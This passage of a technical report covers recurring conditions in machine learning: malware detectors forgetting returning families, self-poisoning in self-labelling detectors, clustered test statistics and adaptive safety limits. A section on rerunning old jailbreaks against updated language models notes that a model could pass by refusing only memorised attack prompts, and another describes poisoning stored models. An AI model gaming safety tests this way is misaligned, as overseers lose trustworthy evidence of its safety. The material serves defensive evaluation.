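Resetting suits a system that adapts without labels and whose original network performs acceptably under every condition. When resetting fails, error typically jumps after each reset, and the network adapts no faster to a returning condition than it did the first time. The resets are then erasing learning that will be needed again, and the team should reset fewer layers or save settings before each reset. If the predictions instead narrow to a few classes between resets, the resets are too far apart.

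Replay is the better choice when the team has labels, may keep old data, and can tell from the inputs which condition applies. If conditions contradict each other and the inputs don't show which one applies, the network does well on most cases but fails on those that the conditions label differently. Its answers to these cases stay near 50% or match the condition with more data. More replay won't help, because the network lacks the information to tell the conditions apart. If new conditions take longer and longer to learn, old data are taking up too much of the training.

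Separate adapters are worth using when the same input needs different predictions under different conditions, and a calendar, a sensor or a few quick labels can identify the current condition. When they fail, an engineer can look for the cause by loading the right adapter by hand. If accuracy recovers, the system was selecting the wrong adapter. If it doesn't, the adapter probably learned from a mixture of conditions, or someone has changed the frozen network it was trained with.

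These checks need a few dozen labelled cases from each condition. Without labels, an operator can still notice a collapse by tracking how often the model makes each prediction. A wrong adapter is harder to detect, because a mail filter that applies summer's rule in autumn may still block a normal share of the mail.

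## Defending against attackers who return to old methods

Unlike a seasonal pattern, an attacker can wait to return until an old method will work again. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, cites earlier research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, read the results and change the code until no scanner flags it. They could use the same check to find out which of their old programs scanners no longer detect.

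*MADAR* (Rahman, Coull and colleagues, 2025) calls the reuse of old malware a retrograde malware attack. When a vendor keeps updating its detector on only the newest samples, the detector gradually stops recognising older malware. An attacker can then send out an old program, or a slightly changed version of one. The paper presents this as a threat model, not as an observed attack.

Attackers also make forecasts less reliable. An attacker who learns that the defence has forecast campaign A can send campaign B instead. SELeCT estimates which concept comes next on the assumption that past transitions are a guide to future ones. In *SoK*, a review of 66 papers on reinforcement learning for security, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) point out that adversaries who adapt violate the assumption of fixed dynamics.

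Malware is easier to handle than the fake invoices in one respect. An old malicious program was always malicious, so P(y|x) has not changed. *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2023) therefore treats drift in malware as virtual drift, and notes that families can become common again as attackers follow trends. Because the labels of old and new samples don't contradict each other, a defender can often replay old samples, whereas an invoice filter would need separate models.

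### Emotet's two comebacks

Emotet was malware that spread through huge waves of spam. The gang behind it went quiet in February 2020 and reappeared that July, according to Sophos' *Emotet malware*. In January 2021, authorities in several countries took down its network of infected computers. On 25 April, they removed the malware from those computers, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) reports some leftover emails in the weeks after the takedown, but no new activity until 15 November, when spam with infected attachments began to arrive again.

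A six-month window of training data would have covered Emotet's first absence, which lasted about five months, but not its second, which lasted about ten. The takedown would also have given staff what seemed like a good reason to delete their Emotet samples.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the new program file for the Emotet malware resembled those from before the takedown. After infecting a computer, however, the malware used encrypted traffic to communicate with the attackers. A detector that examined program files therefore had a reasonable chance of recognising it, but one that relied on reading network traffic would have been able to read little of it.

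Emotet also stands out in EMBER, a standard dataset on a million Windows programs, mostly from 2018. Rahman and colleagues found it among the ten most common malware families (groups of programs that share much of their code) in 11 of the 12 months. The next most persistent families, Fareit and Zusy, made the top ten in eight and seven months.

Most families came and went faster. Of the 913 that appeared in January, only 551 appeared in February, along with 425 others. The researchers call those 425 new, but their data start in January, so some may have been older families coming back. The monthly counts add up to about 10,000 for 2,899 distinct families, so the average family appeared in only three or four months of the year.

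### Testing malware detectors in time order

Researchers have often tested malware detectors by splitting a collection of programs at random into training and test sets. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, an extended version of a 2019 paper, show how misleading this is and set three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
2. In each test period, the malware and the harmless programs must come from the same dates. Otherwise, the detector may learn to tell old programs from new ones.
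3. The share of malware in the test must match its share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android apps in the years they studied.

One study tested malware detectors on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. When the apps were split at random into training and test sets, a well-known detector called Drebin had an F1 score of 0.85. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught. When Drebin was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on later ones, its score fell to 0.47. A neural network with the same inputs fell from 0.84 to 0.36. A random split usually puts at least one sample of every malware family into the training set, which makes the rest of the family easy to recognise.

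Tests that follow these rules don't measure forgetting. Kan and colleagues warn that tests on past malware can be misleading, because a model that has seen one variant of a family will probably recognise similar ones. That objection is fair if the model isn't updated, but a vendor that updates its model needs to know whether it still recognises past malware. Evaluators can check this while keeping the test in time order by separately scoring families that reappear after an absence.

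Scores for each malware family are useful because a few families can dominate the average. *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers* (Chow, Kan and colleagues, 2023) traced most of the performance drop it studied to two families. *LAMDA* (2025) can be used to test returns over longer periods, with more than a million Android apps from 1,380 families, collected between 2013 and 2025. It has no samples from 2015, so a family that is missing only in that year may never have gone away.

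### Replaying old samples or training on recent ones

Rahman and colleagues compared ways of updating a neural network monthly on the Windows programs and yearly on Android apps from 2008 to 2016. After each update, they tested the network on every period so far. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data at each update | Windows | Android |
|---|---|---|
| New samples only | 93.1 | 94.4 |
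| New samples and up to 1,000 old ones chosen by MADAR | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| New samples and up to 50,000 old ones chosen at random | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| New samples and up to 50,000 old ones chosen by MADAR | 95.4 | 96.9 |
| All samples so far | 96.4 | 97.3 |

The version of MADAR in the table replays malware from each family in proportion to the family's size, choosing half typical and half unusual samples. With 50,000 samples, this did no better than random sampling, within the margin of error. In a harder task, where the network had to name the family, MADAR averaged 85.8% with 20,000 old samples, compared with 66.8% for the best earlier method.

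The accuracy figures for Android make replay look less useful than it is. Almost nine in ten of the apps were harmless, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be about 89% accurate. The benefit is clearer in the error rate, which replaying 50,000 old samples reduced from 5.6% to 3.1%, close to the 2.7% achieved by training on all the data.

A detector's average performance can also improve while it loses malware it used to catch. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) calls this security regression and measures it by the negative flip rate, the share of samples that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 old malware samples before an update and 910 afterwards. If it now catches 40 that it used to miss and misses 30 that it used to catch, detection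 has improved by one percentage point, but the negative flip rate is 3%, and an attacker can evade the detector by reusing any one of those 30.

The test used 75,000 Android apps from 2017 to 2019, with an update for every three months of data. The figures are percentages of malware from past and current periods, averaged over the updates.

| Update method | Newly missed | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| New samples only | 3.17 | 84.0 |
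| New samples and a store of 200 old ones | 2.76 | 83.2 |
| New samples, with a penalty for changed outputs | 1.05 | 83.7 |
| All samples so far | 1.16 | 87.1 |

The penalty discourages the new model from departing from the old model's outputs, especially on samples that the old model classified correctly. It removed two-thirds of the regression without storing old samples. But on a second data set, it lowered the share of malware caught from 84.9% to 81.3%. A model that hardly changes will rarely misclassify samples that the old model got right, so evaluators should report the flip rate together with the detection rate. With a simpler, linear model, several of the usual update methods had flip rates above 6%.

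Antivirus products also use signatures, which identify known samples. A signature still catches an unchanged old program after the model has forgotten it, but it can fail if the attacker modifies the program slightly. Ghiani and colleagues note that a small number of Android families stay dominant for years by producing such variants, so old samples remain useful for training. Both studies tested forgetting on samples from the earlier periods. A family that returns after a long absence may have changed since then, which would probably make the losses larger.

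A company that can't keep old samples could use a method such as *FreeMOCA* (2026), which preserves earlier knowledge using only the model's weights. In tests where new malware families kept appearing, it beat 11 other methods by between 1 and 57 percentage points, so its advantage depends mostly on which method it is compared with.

### DroidEvolver and learning from its own labels

Experts need time to label new malware. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *DroidEvolver*, therefore built an Android detector that needs no correct labels after its initial training. Xu (2018), in *Advanced Malware Detection for Android Platform*, the thesis behind it, divides the design into when to update, what to learn from and how to update. *MORPH* (2024) and *LFreeDA* (2025) describe how the system does this with a pool of five linear models:

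1. It calculates a score for each model that shows whether the model is "aging", or falling out of date.
2. It leaves the aging models out and combines the weighted scores of the others into a decision, malicious or harmless.
3. It treats that decision as the correct label and uses it to retrain models that disagree.

DroidEvolver has a pool of several models, but it doesn't have a store in the sense used so far, because the models keep learning and the system doesn't save their earlier versions.

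In its original evaluation, the malware detector DroidEvolver had an F1 score of 95.27% after training on 6,286 apps from 2011, and the score fell by an average of only 1.06% a year over the next five years. In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) removed sources of bias from that evaluation and found that performance soon deteriorated because the system trained on its own mistakes, a problem they call self-poisoning.

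The proportion of malware may be part of the explanation. About half of the apps in the original data were malicious, far more than in normal use. Suppose the pool flags 90% of malicious apps and 5% of harmless ones. If 500 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it flags 450 malicious apps and 25 harmless ones, so about 5% of its malware labels are wrong. If only 100 are malicious, it flags 90 malicious apps and 45 harmless ones, so a third of its malware labels are wrong.

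Self-labelling is especially risky when an old malware family returns. Suppose two of the five models still detect it and three do not. The majority vote then labels the malware harmless, and if the system retrains the two correct models on that label, it loses its remaining ability to detect the family.

Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed an improved version, DroidEvolver++, but *ADAPT* (2025) reports that this version also suffers from self-poisoning. According to *MORPH*, correct labels for selected new samples can reduce the problem. A team can also keep a fixed set of old malware with verified labels, test every update on it, and reject any update that misses samples the previous version caught.

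### Checking old jailbreaks after an update

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. When a developer fixes one, later training for other purposes may undo the fix, just as a malware detector can lose its ability to recognize an old malware family. The flip rates above are for malware detectors, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens in language models, but developers can measure it the same way.

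Defenders need a regression suite, a collection of attacks that once worked, to rerun after every change to the system. They should count the attacks that the previous version blocked but the new one doesn't, even if the total number of successful attacks has fallen. They should run each prompt many times, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If an attack works once in 20 attempts on average, a single run will miss it 95% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

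The suite also needs reworded attacks that the developer never uses for training. Otherwise, a model could pass by refusing only the exact prompts it has seen, much as a signature catches only known samples. The suite should include harmless requests that resemble the attacks too, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

The developer should run the suite on the complete product, because a change in the surrounding code can bring old behaviour back, as it did with Grok.

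### Attacks on the store

An attacker can also target the store of past models. Mislabelled samples can corrupt a stored model long before the system recalls it, and nobody may notice until then. An attacker might also make current inputs resemble those of an earlier period, so that the system recalls a model with a weakness the attacker knows.

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) study evasion and poisoning attacks on drift detectors. They point out that drift detectors differ from malware classifiers in purpose and technique. A team therefore can't assume that protecting the classifier also protects the part of the system that decides when to switch models.

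The team can make poisoning harder by recording where each stored sample came from, limiting how many come from any one source, and testing every stored model on trusted examples before recalling it. It can limit the harm from a false recall by keeping the live model running and blocking whatever either model flags. If the live model flags messages that the recalled model would allow, people could check a sample before those messages are released. Blocking what either model flags causes more false alarms, but it prevents an attacker from using a recall to switch off a working defence.

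### How long to keep a defence

A quiet period is weak evidence that an attack is gone for good. Emotet came back after the authorities had seized its servers and removed it from infected computers. A team should keep samples of an attack for as long as the attack could still work, which for malware may mean until almost nobody uses the software it targets. Fraud that deceives people has no such end date. If the training set has to stay small, limiting the number of samples per family is safer than limiting their age. If privacy law requires the team to delete samples, it may still be able to keep a signature.

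A team can retire a defence if the attack it targets can no longer work or if other defences now catch that attack. To check whether they do, the team can switch the defence off in a copy of the system and test the copy on old samples and new variants of the attack. If some get through, the decision to retire the defence depends on how likely the attack is to return and how many false alarms the defence causes.

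Suppose a mail provider has a special filter for an old payment fraud, which has a 20% chance of returning in any year. All figures are invented. If the fraud returned, 40 customers would lose $2,000 each before the main system relearned it, compared with 5 customers if the filter were always on. But the filter would block 1,200 genuine messages a year, at a cost of $10 each, and upkeep would cost another $3,000.

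The provider could instead keep the filter ready but switched off, and turn it on for a month once staff confirm that the fraud is back. In that case, 10 customers would lose money and the false alarms would cost $1,000.

| Option | Cost every year | Added cost if the fraud returns | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the filter | $0 | $80,000 | $16,000 |
| Keep it always on | $15,000 | $10,000 | $17,000 |
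| Keep it ready but off | $3,000 | $21,000 | $7,200 |

Keeping the filter always on costs more than deleting it, because it raises false alarms even in years without fraud. Keeping it switched off but ready to use costs much less than either, provided that staff react in time. If they switched it on only after 32 customers had lost money, this option would cost as much as deletion. Deletion is the cheapest option if the yearly chance of the fraud returning is below about 5%.

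The calculation so far assumes that the fraud, like a season, is equally likely to return whatever the defence. Now suppose the fraudsters test their old messages from time to time and usually give up if the filter blocks them. The chance of a return might then be 4% a year while the filter is on and 20% otherwise. Keeping the filter always on would cost $15,400 a year, less than deleting it, but keeping it ready would still cost the least.

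A team that used only its records from years when the filter was on would estimate a 4% chance that attackers return to the old method, and an expected cost of $3,200 from deleting the filter. Once the filter was deleted, the chance would rise to 20% and the expected cost to $16,000.

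## Designing safety tests for conditions that return

A safety test misleads when a team measures failures under some conditions and applies the result to others, as does a fraud estimate taken only from years when the filter was on. A team that sees a system fail in 0.01% of test cases and predicts the same rate in use is relying on the stationarity assumption, which is that later use will involve the same conditions as the test, in the same proportions.

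Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three requirements for inferring a model's behavior in use from its behavior in a test. The sample has to be large enough, the test inputs have to represent those in use, and success has to carry over to inputs that were not in the test. Returning conditions make the second requirement harder to meet. They also make the first harder to meet, because the usual sample-size formulas assume independent cases, and cases from the same occurrence of a condition tend to be similar.

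### How an average hides a condition

Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 cases under condition A and once in 100 under condition B. Its overall failure rate is

(share of A × 0.0001) + (share of B × 0.01).

| Share of B in use | Overall failure rate | Failures per million cases | Part of the failures that occur in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 100 | None |
| 5% | 0.06% | 595 | 84% |
| 30% | 0.31% | 3,070 | 98% |

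A team that tests only in A would measure a rate of 0.01%. The true rate is about six times as high when B makes up 5% of use, and about 31 times as high when B makes up 30%, even though nobody has changed the system.

Testing A and B in the right proportions would correct the estimate of the average yearly failure rate, but B may occur in a single stretch. If the system handles a million cases a year and B lasts for 18 days, users experience about 27 failures a day during B and one every three or four days the rest of the year. Staffing levels or a damage limit based on the yearly average would be far too low during B.

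The team should therefore report the failure rate for each condition and the shares of A and B it assumed. Anyone who expects different shares can then recalculate the overall rate. If nobody can estimate the shares, the team should plan for the highest of these failure rates, here 1%, because no mixture of A and B can have a higher overall rate.

### How 3,000 cases can count as 97

If a system passes all n independent test cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. For 3,000 cases, the bound is about 0.1%.

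Now suppose the 3,000 cases came from 10 episodes of 300 cases each, where an episode is one unbroken stretch of a condition, such as a single spam campaign. Messages from one campaign share wording and senders, so the filter tends to get them all right or all wrong. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this on a scale where 0 means that cases from the same episode are no more alike than others and 1 means that they all have the same result. The correction used earlier for near-identical copies of a message applies here too. It comes from survey research, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains. With n cases in total and m in each episode,

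effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

If ρ is 0.1, this gives 3,000 / (1 + 299 × 0.1) = 3,000 / 30.9, or about 97. The upper bound is then 3/97, or about 3%, which is about 30 times the figure the team would have reported. The table shows how the bound depends on the number of episodes, with ρ still at 0.1.

| Episodes | Cases in each | Total cases | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
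|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 97 | 3% |
| 10 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 100 | 3% |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 769 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 0.12% |

Collecting ten times as many cases from the same ten episodes adds almost no information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which studied language models that judge the same item repeatedly, shows that the effective sample size within a group can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the group's members. For the most consistent model, going from ten judgments to twenty raised the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123. If ρ is 0.1, a campaign never counts for more than ten independent messages, however many the team labels.

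The correction is only approximate for an upper bound with zero failures, because it describes how grouping increases the variance of an average. The team can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, so it has to take the value from earlier tests or try several. In the example, a ρ of 0.01 would give a bound of 0.4%, while 0.3 would give about 9%. A cruder check counts each episode as a single case, so it doesn't need ρ. Ten independent episodes without a failure show only that the share of episodes with any failure is below about 26%.

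Published benchmarks can also contain many related questions, which provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests language models on questions about industrial maintenance, with an average of about 45 questions generated from each rule. The correlation within a rule was about 0.9, so the benchmark provided as much evidence as about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error for a model with 75% accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and the benchmark could no longer separate the three leading models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), adjusting for related questions made standard errors up to three times as large.

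### Failures that one pass misses

Failures can also cluster in time. Suppose a filter handles a million messages a year, conditions switch 20 times, and the filter fails on 30% of the first 100 messages after each switch but on none of the others. Only 0.2% of messages fall in those periods. A random sample of 3,000 messages would contain about six of them and fewer than two failures on average, with a 17% chance of containing no failures. If a team instead tested the first 100 messages after each of five switches, it would find about 150 failures in 500 messages.

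Other failures build up slowly. RoTTA, a method for adapting without labels, became worse than an unadapted network only from the seventh visit onwards, so it would have looked like the better choice in a test with a single pass through the conditions.

In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) proposes measures that relate failures to the times when conditions switch. The experiments used a simulated car merging onto a highway, where the density, speed and aggressiveness of the traffic switched from time to time. A violation is a time step in which the car collides or comes too close to another vehicle. The early violation rate covers the first 1,000 steps after each switch, and the tail violation rate covers steps 3,000 to 5,000. Peak risk is the highest violation rate in any stretch of 1,000 steps. The table gives averages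 over ten runs, in per cent.

| System | Early violations | Tail violations | Peak risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.9 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Penalty for risky actions during learning | 5.6 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Shield that replaces risky actions | 5.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Penalty and shield | 4.4 | 4.0 | 5.4 |

The protected systems forecast how much the traffic is about to change and compare this with past changes from which the car recovered safely. If the forecast change is larger, they become stricter about which actions they allow or penalise. The shield alone did best on tail violations and peak risk. The combination did best on early violations, though the margins of error for the early rates overlap widely.

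The measures are useful, but these results do not show that failures cluster after a switch, because the unprotected system's early and tail rates are almost equal. The traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each early window contained about 500 further switches and the system never had time to settle. Even at the slowest rate of change that Tomashevskiy tried, 1% per step, a window would contain about ten more switches. Measuring recovery time requires holding each condition for longer than the longest window, here more than 5,000 steps.

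### A test procedure

A team can design its test around these problems in seven steps. The figures are invented unless a source is named.

1. **List the conditions.** The cross-period table shows which past periods need different models. Incident reports and the calendar can add conditions too short or too rare to appear in it. The list will be incomplete, and the log indicates by how much. If 100 weekly episodes include three conditions that occurred only once, the chance that next week brings a condition not on the list is roughly 3 in 100. This rule, known as the Good–Turing estimate, itself assumes that the future resembles the log.
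2. **Estimate how often each condition occurs, as a range.** If a fraud campaign was active in 3 of the last 24 months, its share is 12.5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 32%. With the failure rates of A and B above, the overall rate could be anywhere between 0.04% and 0.33%. For a condition that an attacker controls, the team should also calculate the result for a share well outside the range.
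3. **Test each condition separately, on as many episodes as possible.** To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the team needs 299 independent cases without a failure, as Kaur also calculates. To show that it is below 0.01%, it needs about 30,000.
4. **Test each transition.** Four conditions allow 12 transitions, counting each direction separately. The tester must not restart the system in between. Many test programs do so before every case, which erases the sliding window, the drift detector's record and whatever else the system carries over from the last condition. The results should include how many cases the system takes to get back to its usual failure rate.
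5. **Repeat the visits.** The test should include at least as many returns as the team expects before the next full test, with absences of different lengths and, on each return, new cases of the same kind.
6. **Force the recall of a wrong model.** The tester loads each stored model under a condition it does not fit, then records how much harm it does and how long the system takes to switch back.
7. **State when the evidence expires.** It should expire if a new condition appears, if the share of a condition leaves its assumed range, or if someone changes the model, its inputs or its instructions. It also needs an end date. With a 3% chance of a new condition each week, the odds are even that one will have appeared after 23 weeks. If a regulator has approved a plan for changing the system, the same triggers belong in that plan.

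Testing a safeguard by forcing a wrong recall takes far fewer trials than waiting for one to occur. Suppose a system would do harm in 90% of such trials if its safeguard were broken and in 10% if it worked. One trial without harm would cut the odds that the safeguard is broken by a factor of nine, and two would cut them by a factor of 81. Kaur calculates that an ordinary benchmark distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as that single trial. The trial is informative because the two harm rates, 90% and 10%, are far apart. If a harsh trial caused harm in 90% of cases whether or not the safeguard worked, passing it would provide no evidence about the safeguard.

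### CUBICS and separate estimates for each situation

A situation-specific rate is useful only if we know how much evidence supports it. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) describes a method for recording that evidence for one component of a larger system, such as the pedestrian detector in a car. Engineers divide the conditions of use by features such as weather and time of day, and each combination is a situation. Evidence can come from tests or from a shadow run.

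For each situation, CUBICS counts successes r and failures s and calculates

belief = r / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)
estimated success rate = belief + 0.5 × uncertainty.

With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1 and the estimate is 50%. Each new case reduces the uncertainty and gives the data more influence on the estimate. If the system can't identify the situation with certainty, it divides the case among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if the probability of rain is 80%, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the failure count for dry weather.

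Herd and colleagues first checked CUBICS in a simulation of 5,000 cases with eight situations, whose true failure rates they had set. The estimates approached the true rates but stayed less certain for rare situations. They then applied CUBICS to the object detector YOLOv12 on a validation set of 10,000 driving images. The recall rate in the table is the share of people in the images whom the detector found.

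| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure is almost the same as the one for clear days and does not reveal the 25% in fog. Combining the separate estimates, weighted by how often each situation occurred, gives the same 65.3% overall, but with 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled count. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the combined uncertainty was 15 to 25 times that of the pooled count. An operator can also use the separate estimates to adjust the total for a different mix of conditions. If a fifth of the people a car meets are in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest are in clear daylight, expected recall is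 57%.

With only 22 people, the 95% interval for fog at dawn or dusk runs from roughly 10% to 44%. Herd and colleagues treat this condition as needing more testing or a restriction on use. But even the top of that range is far below the clear-day figure, which supports restricting use immediately. The main doubt is whether the 22 cases are independent, since people in the same image share the same fog. CUBICS counts them as separate trials, but if they came from only a few images, the interval should be wider.

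Mislabeled situations are a more serious weakness than the paper suggests. Herd and colleagues moved clear-day cases into other situations and concluded that this mainly blurs the differences between situations and doesn't create false confidence. But their formulas imply that it can create false confidence when the situation is rare. Moving 1% of the clear-day cases, about 42 people, into fog at dawn or dusk would raise the estimate for that situation from 25% to about 51% and lower the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.03. The detector would seem twice as good, and the evidence for it would seem stronger.

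CUBICS also assumes that the failure rate within a situation never changes, so it gives old cases the same weight as new ones. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this can make it overconfident when performance drifts, and they suggest discounting old evidence over time. For recurring conditions, a discount based only on age would reduce the weight of last winter's evidence just before the next winter. It would be better to discount evidence when the detector or its surroundings change, and to check a few new cases each time a situation returns.

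### Limits that change with the conditions

Once a team knows where its system is weak, it can set stricter limits for those conditions. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tested such limits in the same highway simulator. Traffic conditions stayed constant within each episode but could change between episodes. An unprotected car trained with DQN, a common learning method, had a collision rate of 5.55% when conditions never changed and 19.12% when they had a 50% chance of changing after each episode. With PPO, another learning method, the rate rose from 5.44% to 16.56%.

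The safety system infers the current conditions from the first moves of an episode and forecasts how they will develop. It cautiously predicts the car's clearance, which is the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a safe distance that grows with speed. It rejects actions that would leave too little clearance, and if no option is acceptable, it takes a cautious action such as braking. The table compares versions of this system when the conditions had a 30% chance of changing, with results averaged over both learning methods.

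| Limit on the car's actions | Collision rate | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.52% | 19.4 |
| Fixed | 6.72% | 27.5 |
| Adapted to the present conditions | 2.74% | 16.3 |
| Also uses forecasts | 2.03% | 15.8 |
| Also allows for forecast errors | 0.21% | 13.8 |

Any limit prevents many collisions, so the comparison with a fixed limit is the most informative. Adapting the limit to current conditions removed more than half of the collisions that remained under a fixed one. The full system had the fewest collisions but also the smallest minimum distance, so a tester who scored only distance would have ranked it last.

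The results come from three runs per setting in one simulator, and the paper reports some of them inconsistently. Its summary of road layouts gives the merging task average collision rates of 14.76% without the safety system and 1.88% with it. The detailed results for that task average 11.76% and 0.34%, which the summary lists for ordinary highway driving, so the two rows may have been swapped. Because the collision rates are averages over all traffic conditions, they also can't show whether the unprotected car crashed more because conditions changed or because it spent more time in difficult traffic. A tester can separate these explanations by keeping each condition's share of the episodes constant while varying how often the conditions switch.

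A limit on the long-run average can miss the same kind of problem. If a rule allows violations in 0.1% of steps, a car may commit 100 of them in 100,000 steps, and all 100 could follow a single switch. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turns the long-run allowance into a limit for each step:

limit = (remaining allowance / remaining steps) × g,

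where g is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. With an allowance of 10 units of risk for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1. If the car uses 8 units in the first 50 steps, the limit falls to 2/50, or 0.04, and in dense traffic with g at 0.5 it falls to 0.02. Across four road layouts, this reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The comparison was only with an unprotected car, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from adapting the limit.

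### A guarantee that lapses, and audits that restore it

Statistical guarantees can fail in the same way as test results. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) gives an example from electricity grids. Operators must make sure that the failure of any single power line will not overload the others. A full calculation for every possible outage takes too long, so they use a quick estimate to give each outage a danger score and skip the full calculation for those that look safe.

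An operator can use past data to set the score below which outages are skipped, so that at most 15% of the skipped outages would overload a line. This guarantee holds only while a given score corresponds to the same risk as before. When a new controller runs the grid closer to its limits, an outage with a low score may become dangerous. Manoharan compared several screening rules under such a shift in simulations of a European grid model with 1,354 connection points.

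| Screening rule | Skipped outages that would overload a line | Outages calculated in full |
|---|---|---|
| Quick estimate only | 33.5% | 1% |
| Quick estimate with a 10% safety margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Cut-off chosen from past data | 67.1% | 0% |
| Full calculation for the highest scores | 6.8% | 47% |
| Fresh audit | 1.1% | 47% |

With the cut-off set from past data, the rate was more than four times its 15% limit. Adjusting the cut-off gradually as results came in helped, but could not bring the rate on this grid below about 50%. Under stress, the quick estimate predicted no overload for 97% of the outages that did cause one, so no cut-off could separate those outages from the safe ones.

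Manoharan's solution is to audit the estimate again at every control decision:

1. The software gives every outage a danger score, using the quick estimate.
2. It picks a random sample of outages, regardless of their scores, and runs the full calculation on them.
3. Starting from the lowest score, it raises the cut-off for as long as the audited outages below it show, with 90% confidence, that at most 15% are dangerous.
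4. It runs the full calculation on every outage above the cut-off and skips the others.

The guarantee now rests on fresh cases from present conditions, so it no longer depends on the future resembling the past. If the quick estimate gets worse, the cut-off falls and the software calculates more outages in full. In another simulation, on a smaller grid, a controller that minimised cost raised the share of dangerous outages from 30% to 61%. The old cut-off let through 16.6%, slightly over the limit. The audit kept the figure at 4.3%, but the software had to calculate 84% of the outages in full.

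The audit limits the rate of dangerous outages among those skipped, but any single skipped outage may still be dangerous. Manoharan therefore suggests always calculating the few outages with the worst consequences. The 15% limit is also loose, and stricter limits need much larger audits. If the sample contains no failures, the smallest audit that can support a limit α with 90% confidence has ln 0.1 / ln(1 − α) cases, rounded up. This gives 15 cases for 15%, 45 for 5%, 230 for 1%, and about 23,000 for the 0.01% failure rate of condition A.

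Combining several control decisions into one audit makes the sample larger and saves more calculations. But the guarantee then covers the average over those decisions, so it can hold even when a dangerous moment is averaged with safe ones. An operator who wants a guarantee for each condition should not combine cases from before and after a switch.

Audits are easy on a power grid because a computer can calculate the right answer for an outage in about 12 milliseconds. A mail provider would have to pay people to label a random sample of messages each time conditions changed, and a lender might wait years to learn whether a loan was repaid.

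### When conditions multiply faster than data

Herd and colleagues raise the objection that there are too many conditions to test them all, because the number of situations is the product of the number of values for each feature. Ten features with three values each give 59,049 situations. Testing each on 299 independent cases would take almost 18 million cases, before counting any transitions. Most situations would have little or no data, so CUBICS's estimates for them would mainly reflect its starting value of 50%.

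Herd and colleagues propose estimating the effect of each feature instead of treating every combination separately. If fog doubles the miss rate and darkness triples it, the predicted miss rate in fog at night is six times the rate in clear daylight. For ten features with three values each, this requires estimating 21 numbers instead of 59,049. The prediction is wrong when features interact, for example if headlights reflected by the fog make darkness much more harmful than usual. Testers can look for such interactions by covering all pairs of values. There are 405 pairs, and each test setting covers 45, so a few dozen well-chosen settings are enough. These tests could still fail to reveal an interaction among three features.

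A team can also merge situations after checking that the model fails at similar rates in them. It can rank the remaining situations by expected harm, which combines how often they occur, how often the system might fail in them and how bad a failure would be. If a situation is dangerous and too rare to test, the team can switch the system off there or require a person to check its decisions. This reduces the number of claims that need evidence, and it may be the only realistic option for failures as rare as one in 10,000.

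None of this covers conditions that nobody has listed. CUBICS assumes its list is complete, so its overall estimate leaves out anything the engineers didn't foresee. A random audit of live cases needs no list, but it reliably finds only fairly common conditions. With 230 independent cases, an audit has a 99% chance of including at least one case from an unknown condition that makes up 2% of use, but only a 21% chance if the condition makes up 0.1%.

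## Testing language models and agents when users and conditions return

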